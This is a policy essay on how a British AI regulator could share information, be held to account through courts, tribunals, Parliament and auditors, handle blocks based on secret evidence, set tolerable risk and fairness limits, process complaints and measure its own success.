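Officials have good reason to be cautious with confidential information, and when the law is unclear, keeping quiet is safer for them. They may go to prison for sharing information without authority, but are unlikely to be prosecuted for failing to mention a fault that later harms patients in another sector.

Some of this caution comes from misunderstanding the law. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published advice on fraud because some companies feared that data protection law prevented them from sharing information about scams. According to the DRCF's annual report, the ICO made clear that companies may share personal information for this purpose if they do so responsibly and proportionately. Regulators could be given similar advice on what information about AI the law already allows them to exchange.

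Many useful findings also contain no secrets. The health regulator can warn others that a model overlooks the word "no" without naming the hospital or software firm, or sharing any patient's letter. If the details matter, the firm can consent to their disclosure.

Anything beyond that requires a change in the law. A statute creating an AI regulator should amend other regulators' laws so that they can share information with it, and should let it share information with them. The statute should also limit how they use that information, because developers will otherwise disclose as little as they can. For example, if a developer gives the laboratory an unreleased model for safety testing, the competition regulator should need separate legal authority to use the results to examine the developer's business plans.

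## Holding the regulator to account

An AI regulator that takes no orders from ministers or companies can still make bad decisions. It might block a safe model because its testers made a mistake, or ban a product that Parliament never meant it to regulate. Outsiders would find these errors hard to spot, because much of the evidence is technical and some is secret.

### Accountability and independence

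Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be penalties. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints, often cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine them.

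A regulator can be accountable in this sense and still be independent, because the forum does not have to be its boss. A court can hold the regulator to account by cancelling its block on a model, but it cannot tell the regulator which model to block next. A minister who demands a block is giving the regulator an instruction rather than holding it to account.

Independence and accountability can still conflict, because officials who expect hostile questions may decide differently. That is useful if it makes them repeat a doubtful test, but harmful if it leads them to approve a dangerous model because the developer employs people in a committee chair's constituency.

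### What each check catches and how much it slows decisions

If a law states the regulator's purpose, a court can cancel decisions made for other reasons. A regulator whose purpose was to protect people's safety and rights could not block a model on the grounds that it would put translators out of work. This check causes almost no delay unless Parliament gives the regulator too many purposes. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024) that many British regulators had accumulated conflicting duties with no order of priority. Davies and Smakman (2024) studied British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions in *New rules?* and warned that extra duties to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much public benefit.

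Publishing reasons makes it easier to catch unequal treatment and decisions made without evidence. Writing them takes days or weeks, but in an emergency the regulator can act first and publish later. Secrecy can let a mistake continue for years. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that the government's automated "Robodebt" system had claimed welfare debts without a legal basis. The tribunal did not publish the rulings and the government did not appeal, so the system kept running until 2019.

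Requiring the regulator to compare costs and benefits exposes rules like the £15m precaution that prevented only £10m of harm. Sunstein would set out this duty in "a sentence or two". Even a briefly worded duty can cause long delays if courts enforce it strictly. In 2011 an American appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors. The court thought the commission had assessed the rule's economic effects badly, and the commission gave up the rule.

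The comparison can show what a decision assumes even when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. Suppose a rule costs £60m a year and would halve the chance of a £10bn disaster. The rule is worthwhile only if the chance of the disaster without it is above 1.2% a year (£60m ÷ (50% × £10bn)). The regulator could publish that figure and explain why it believes the real chance is higher, which would give a committee a specific claim to question.

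An appeal can cover only the legality of the regulator's decision, or its merits too. A court reviewing legality decides whether the regulator had the power to act, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion that a reasonable regulator could have reached. A tribunal reviewing the merits can also find that the regulator was wrong. For example, a regulator might block a model after a cyberattack test in which a setup error gave the model too much access. A court limited to legality might leave the block in place if a reasonable official could still have thought the model dangerous. A merits tribunal could order a new test and base its decision on the result.

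Merits appeals can be slow. In 2010 Ofcom ordered the broadcaster Sky to offer its main sports channels to rivals at prices Ofcom set. A tribunal rejected Ofcom's reasoning in 2012, a higher court reopened the case, and Ofcom dropped the order in 2015. Parliament has since limited many appeals against Ofcom to questions of legality, but those can take just as long to settle. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, £7.5m. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no authority over Clearview's work for foreign police, and a higher tribunal largely disagreed in 2025.

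For AI, merits appeals make most sense for decisions about a single model, where a factual mistake is likely and one company bears most of the burden. Legality is a better test for codes of practice, which involve choices that judges have no special skill in making.

The law must also specify whether a block stays in force during an appeal. In the earlier example of prior approval, only about 7.5% of blocked releases were dangerous. Each release was worth £50m over two years, and a dangerous one did £2bn of harm. If that harm is equally likely to occur at any point in the two years, keeping the block during a six-month appeal costs £12.5m in lost benefits, while lifting it costs £37.5m in expected harm (7.5% × 25% × £2bn). The block should therefore stay, even though it is probably mistaken. If a dangerous release would do only £500m of harm, the expected harm falls to about £9m and the court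 should lift the block.

Parliamentary committees can raise matters that never reach a court, such as whether the regulator is focusing on the wrong risks. Preparing for a hearing takes the regulator only a few days. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to four AI companies before questioning the AI Security Institute and senior officials.

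The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee found that parliamentary scrutiny of regulators is often "reactive and piecemeal", because the UK has about 90 regulators and committees have little time for each. It proposed an Office for Regulatory Performance to help those committees. Bishop, in *House of Lords report provides clear direction for regulatory reform*, agreed with the finding but thought some of the proposals needed more detail. An earlier committee had recommended a joint committee of both Houses for digital regulation, as one of its members recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report) Debate* (2024). A joint committee would suit an AI regulator better, because the same members could build up knowledge over several years. They could also place specialist advisers inside the regulator, as the Treasury Committee did after the 2008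 crisis to review the financial regulator's reports on failed banks.

The National Audit Office could find out whether the regulator wasted money, for example on a testing laboratory that hardly anyone used. Auditors work after the event, so they cause little delay, but they cannot undo the regulator's decision if it wrongly blocks a release.

An expiry date helps remove outdated rules, such as a computing threshold that covers far more models than Parliament intended. In 2014 Parliament passed a law on phone and internet records in under a week but made it expire at the end of 2016, which forced MPs to debate a fuller replacement. But useful laws can also expire by accident. An American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in 2025 during a budget dispute. It is safer to put expiry dates on technical thresholds and give the regulator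 itself only a review date. If the regulator had an expiry date, companies that dislike it could focus their lobbying on blocking its renewal.

### A release blocked on secret evidence

Suppose an informant tells British intelligence that a foreign hacking group can get around the safeguards on a new model from Alder, the invented developer, and plans to use the model to attack hospitals. The regulator blocks the model's release in Britain. A full explanation could expose the informant, so the regulator tells Alder only that the model endangers national security, and Alder appeals.

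The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the High Court hear part of a civil case in secret. The judge would see the secret evidence, but Alder and its lawyers would not. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, would argue for Alder in the secret hearing. Once she had seen the evidence, she normally could not discuss it with Alder, so she could not ask its engineers whether the attack would work. The act covers only the higher courts, so if AI appeals went to a specialist tribunal, the AI law would need its own rules for secret hearings.

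Alder might receive a summary, but it might not be useful. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects whose movements the government had restricted must be told enough of the case against them to instruct their lawyers. Two years later it decided that this requirement did not apply to every kind of case.

Courts sometimes overrule the government in such disputes. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court cancelled the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury could not justify singling out one bank. The court held its first secret hearing in the case and concluded that the secret material had made no difference. The ruling came more than three and a half years after the order, and Alder's model would be obsolete after a delay that long.

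A panel of technical experts with security clearance could try the attack on the model, which a judge cannot do. Britain has a similar arrangement for secret orders that require technology companies to help with surveillance. If a company objects, a board with members from industry and the intelligence agencies examines the technical side, and a judicial commissioner considers whether the order is proportionate. A minister then decides, but needs a senior commissioner's approval to confirm the order. In Alder's case, a judge should have the last word, because the minister may have wanted the block. The panel would be hard to staff, since many of the people who could do the work have ties to Alder, its rivals or the agencies.

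The Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, can see secret material that other committees cannot. Ministers can withhold some of it, and the Prime Minister can remove passages from the committee's reports. Parliament would first have to add the AI regulator to the committee's remit. The committee could not lift a secret block, but it might notice a pattern over several years, such as blocks falling mostly on companies in dispute with the government. Publication can also be slow. The committee sent the Prime Minister its report on Russia in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, partly because of an election.

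Alder's case is easier to handle than most secret cases because the weakness is in Alder's own model, and Alder is best able to fix it. The informant's identity has to stay secret, but if the regulator's testers can reproduce the attack, they can show it to a few Alder engineers without revealing how they heard of it. The regulator can then defend the block with its own test results. In January 2025, the US Supreme Court similarly relied on the public record, not the government's classified evidence, when it upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok.

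Companies also withhold information. In November 2026 Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A company that appeals against a block should have to show the court or panel all its relevant test results, including unfavourable ones.

### Who decides how much harm is tolerable

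Testers can estimate how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women, but deciding what rate is acceptable is a value judgment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. The first of the ten gaps it listed in British law was the lack of definitions of harm and limits on risk.

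A hypothetical hiring tool shows why such limits involve more than technical skill. It selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in each of two groups, but more people in one group have the required experience.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 | 160 |
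| Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 32% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The tool has the same error rates for both groups, so it is fair by one common measure. But group B's selection rate is only 64% of group A's, and a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978 treats anything below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. Selected people from group B are also much less likely to be qualified than those from group A, which could make employers distrust the whole group. No useful tool could equalise all three measures while the share of qualified people differs between the groups, so somebody has to choose which measure matters most.

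Nobody can measure catastrophic risk well enough to enforce a precise limit on it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. For 50 deaths, that is 0.01 expected deaths a year. By the same standard, the limit for an AI disaster that killed a million people would be one in 100 million a year. No current test could show that a model met it. Parliament would therefore have to set a limit that testers can check, such as a ban on releasing models that can take over a well-defended network without help.

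Parliament should decide what to ban and which kinds of harm matter most, because voters can dismiss its members. It has too little time to set a numerical limit for every use of AI, so the regulator could propose the limits and Parliament could approve them. Standards bodies can specify how to count errors, but they should not decide how many are acceptable. Davies and Smakman argue that regulators and independent bodies should lead in developing measures, because regulated companies could design ones that suit themselves.

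The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a public consultation on which uses of AI to ban. A consultation can reveal facts and objections that officials have missed, but it does not measure public opinion, because people choose whether to take part. A company with twenty policy staff will find it easier to reply than a rejected job applicant will. A randomly chosen panel of citizens would be more representative.

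Ministers may prefer to leave hard choices to the regulator. The House of Lords committee found that ministers' guidance to regulators often listed many government interests without indicating how to make trade-offs between them. The committee wanted regulators' boards to be able to ask for guidance on political choices. If a minister had to reply in public, for instance on which measure of fairness should take priority, voters would know who had made the decision.

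### Complaints and redress

The Joint Committee's plan to make the regulator the central point of contact for concerns about AI could give it a lot of work. The Information Commissioner's Office received about 42,000 data protection complaints in 2024/25. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received about 306,000 new complaints that year, up from about 199,000 the year before, partly because of a dispute over car finance. AI complaints could rise just as suddenly if many companies used the same faulty model.

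Suppose the AI regulator receives 40,000 complaints a year and each employee works 1,600 hours a year. The regulator needs about 13 people if staff spend half an hour recording each complaint and sending it to the right body, but 250 if they spend ten hours investigating each one.

The body that receives a complaint might not settle it. In 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Information Commissioner does not have to reach a final decision on the merits of every complaint. Davies and Smakman suggest an ombudsman-style service for sectors that have no way to settle disputes. The service could also direct people to the right regulator. The Financial Ombudsman is a good model because it is free for consumers and can order a firm to pay compensation. A similar service could have decided the Uber Eats driver's case without a lawsuit.

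The regulator also has to use what complainants tell it. Before the investment firm London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, members of the public had warned the Financial Conduct Authority about it. An independent investigation found that the authority's call centre had failed to pass some allegations of fraud to the staff who supervised firms. About 11,600 people had invested a total of £237m. The law protects the authority from most claims for damages, so they could not easily sue it, though the government later compensated many of them. An AI law should provide for compensation when the regulator's serious failures cause losses.

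Complaints will also miss people who do not know that AI affected them. Rijo reported that the Joint Committee wants deployers of systems with significant effects to disclose their use of AI and give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of its purpose. Even then, a rejected job applicant cannot see how the tool treated other applicants. The regulator therefore has to test some tools that nobody has complained about.

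### Measures of success

A regulator can easily count its inspections, fines and published guides, but these counts may show only that its staff are busy. The House of Lords committee wanted measures to focus on outcomes, and wanted outsiders to check them so that regulators were not "marking their own homework".

An agency can carry out many checks and still miss most of what it is looking for. American airport screeners were checking huge numbers of passengers every day in 2015, when undercover inspectors got fake weapons and explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. An audit office could test an AI regulator in a similar way, by giving the regulator's testers models with planted faults.

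| Measure | What it rewards | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults found | Competent testing | Testers may learn to recognise planted faults |
| Share of serious incidents the regulator discovers before the press does | Good monitoring and reporting | Officials may define "serious" too narrowly |
| Average wait for models later found to be safe | Quick decisions | Officials may rush difficult cases |
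| Share of justified complaints that lead to a remedy within three months | Useful redress | Staff may reject difficult complaints early |

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of the regulator's performance, especially at first, because it will probably rise as companies learn to report them. The number of disasters is not much better, because a country may avoid them for years by luck. The audit office could learn more by retesting a random sample of previously approved and refused models every year with newer methods. This would reveal unsafe models that were approved, as well as safe models that were refused, a mistake nobody would otherwise notice.
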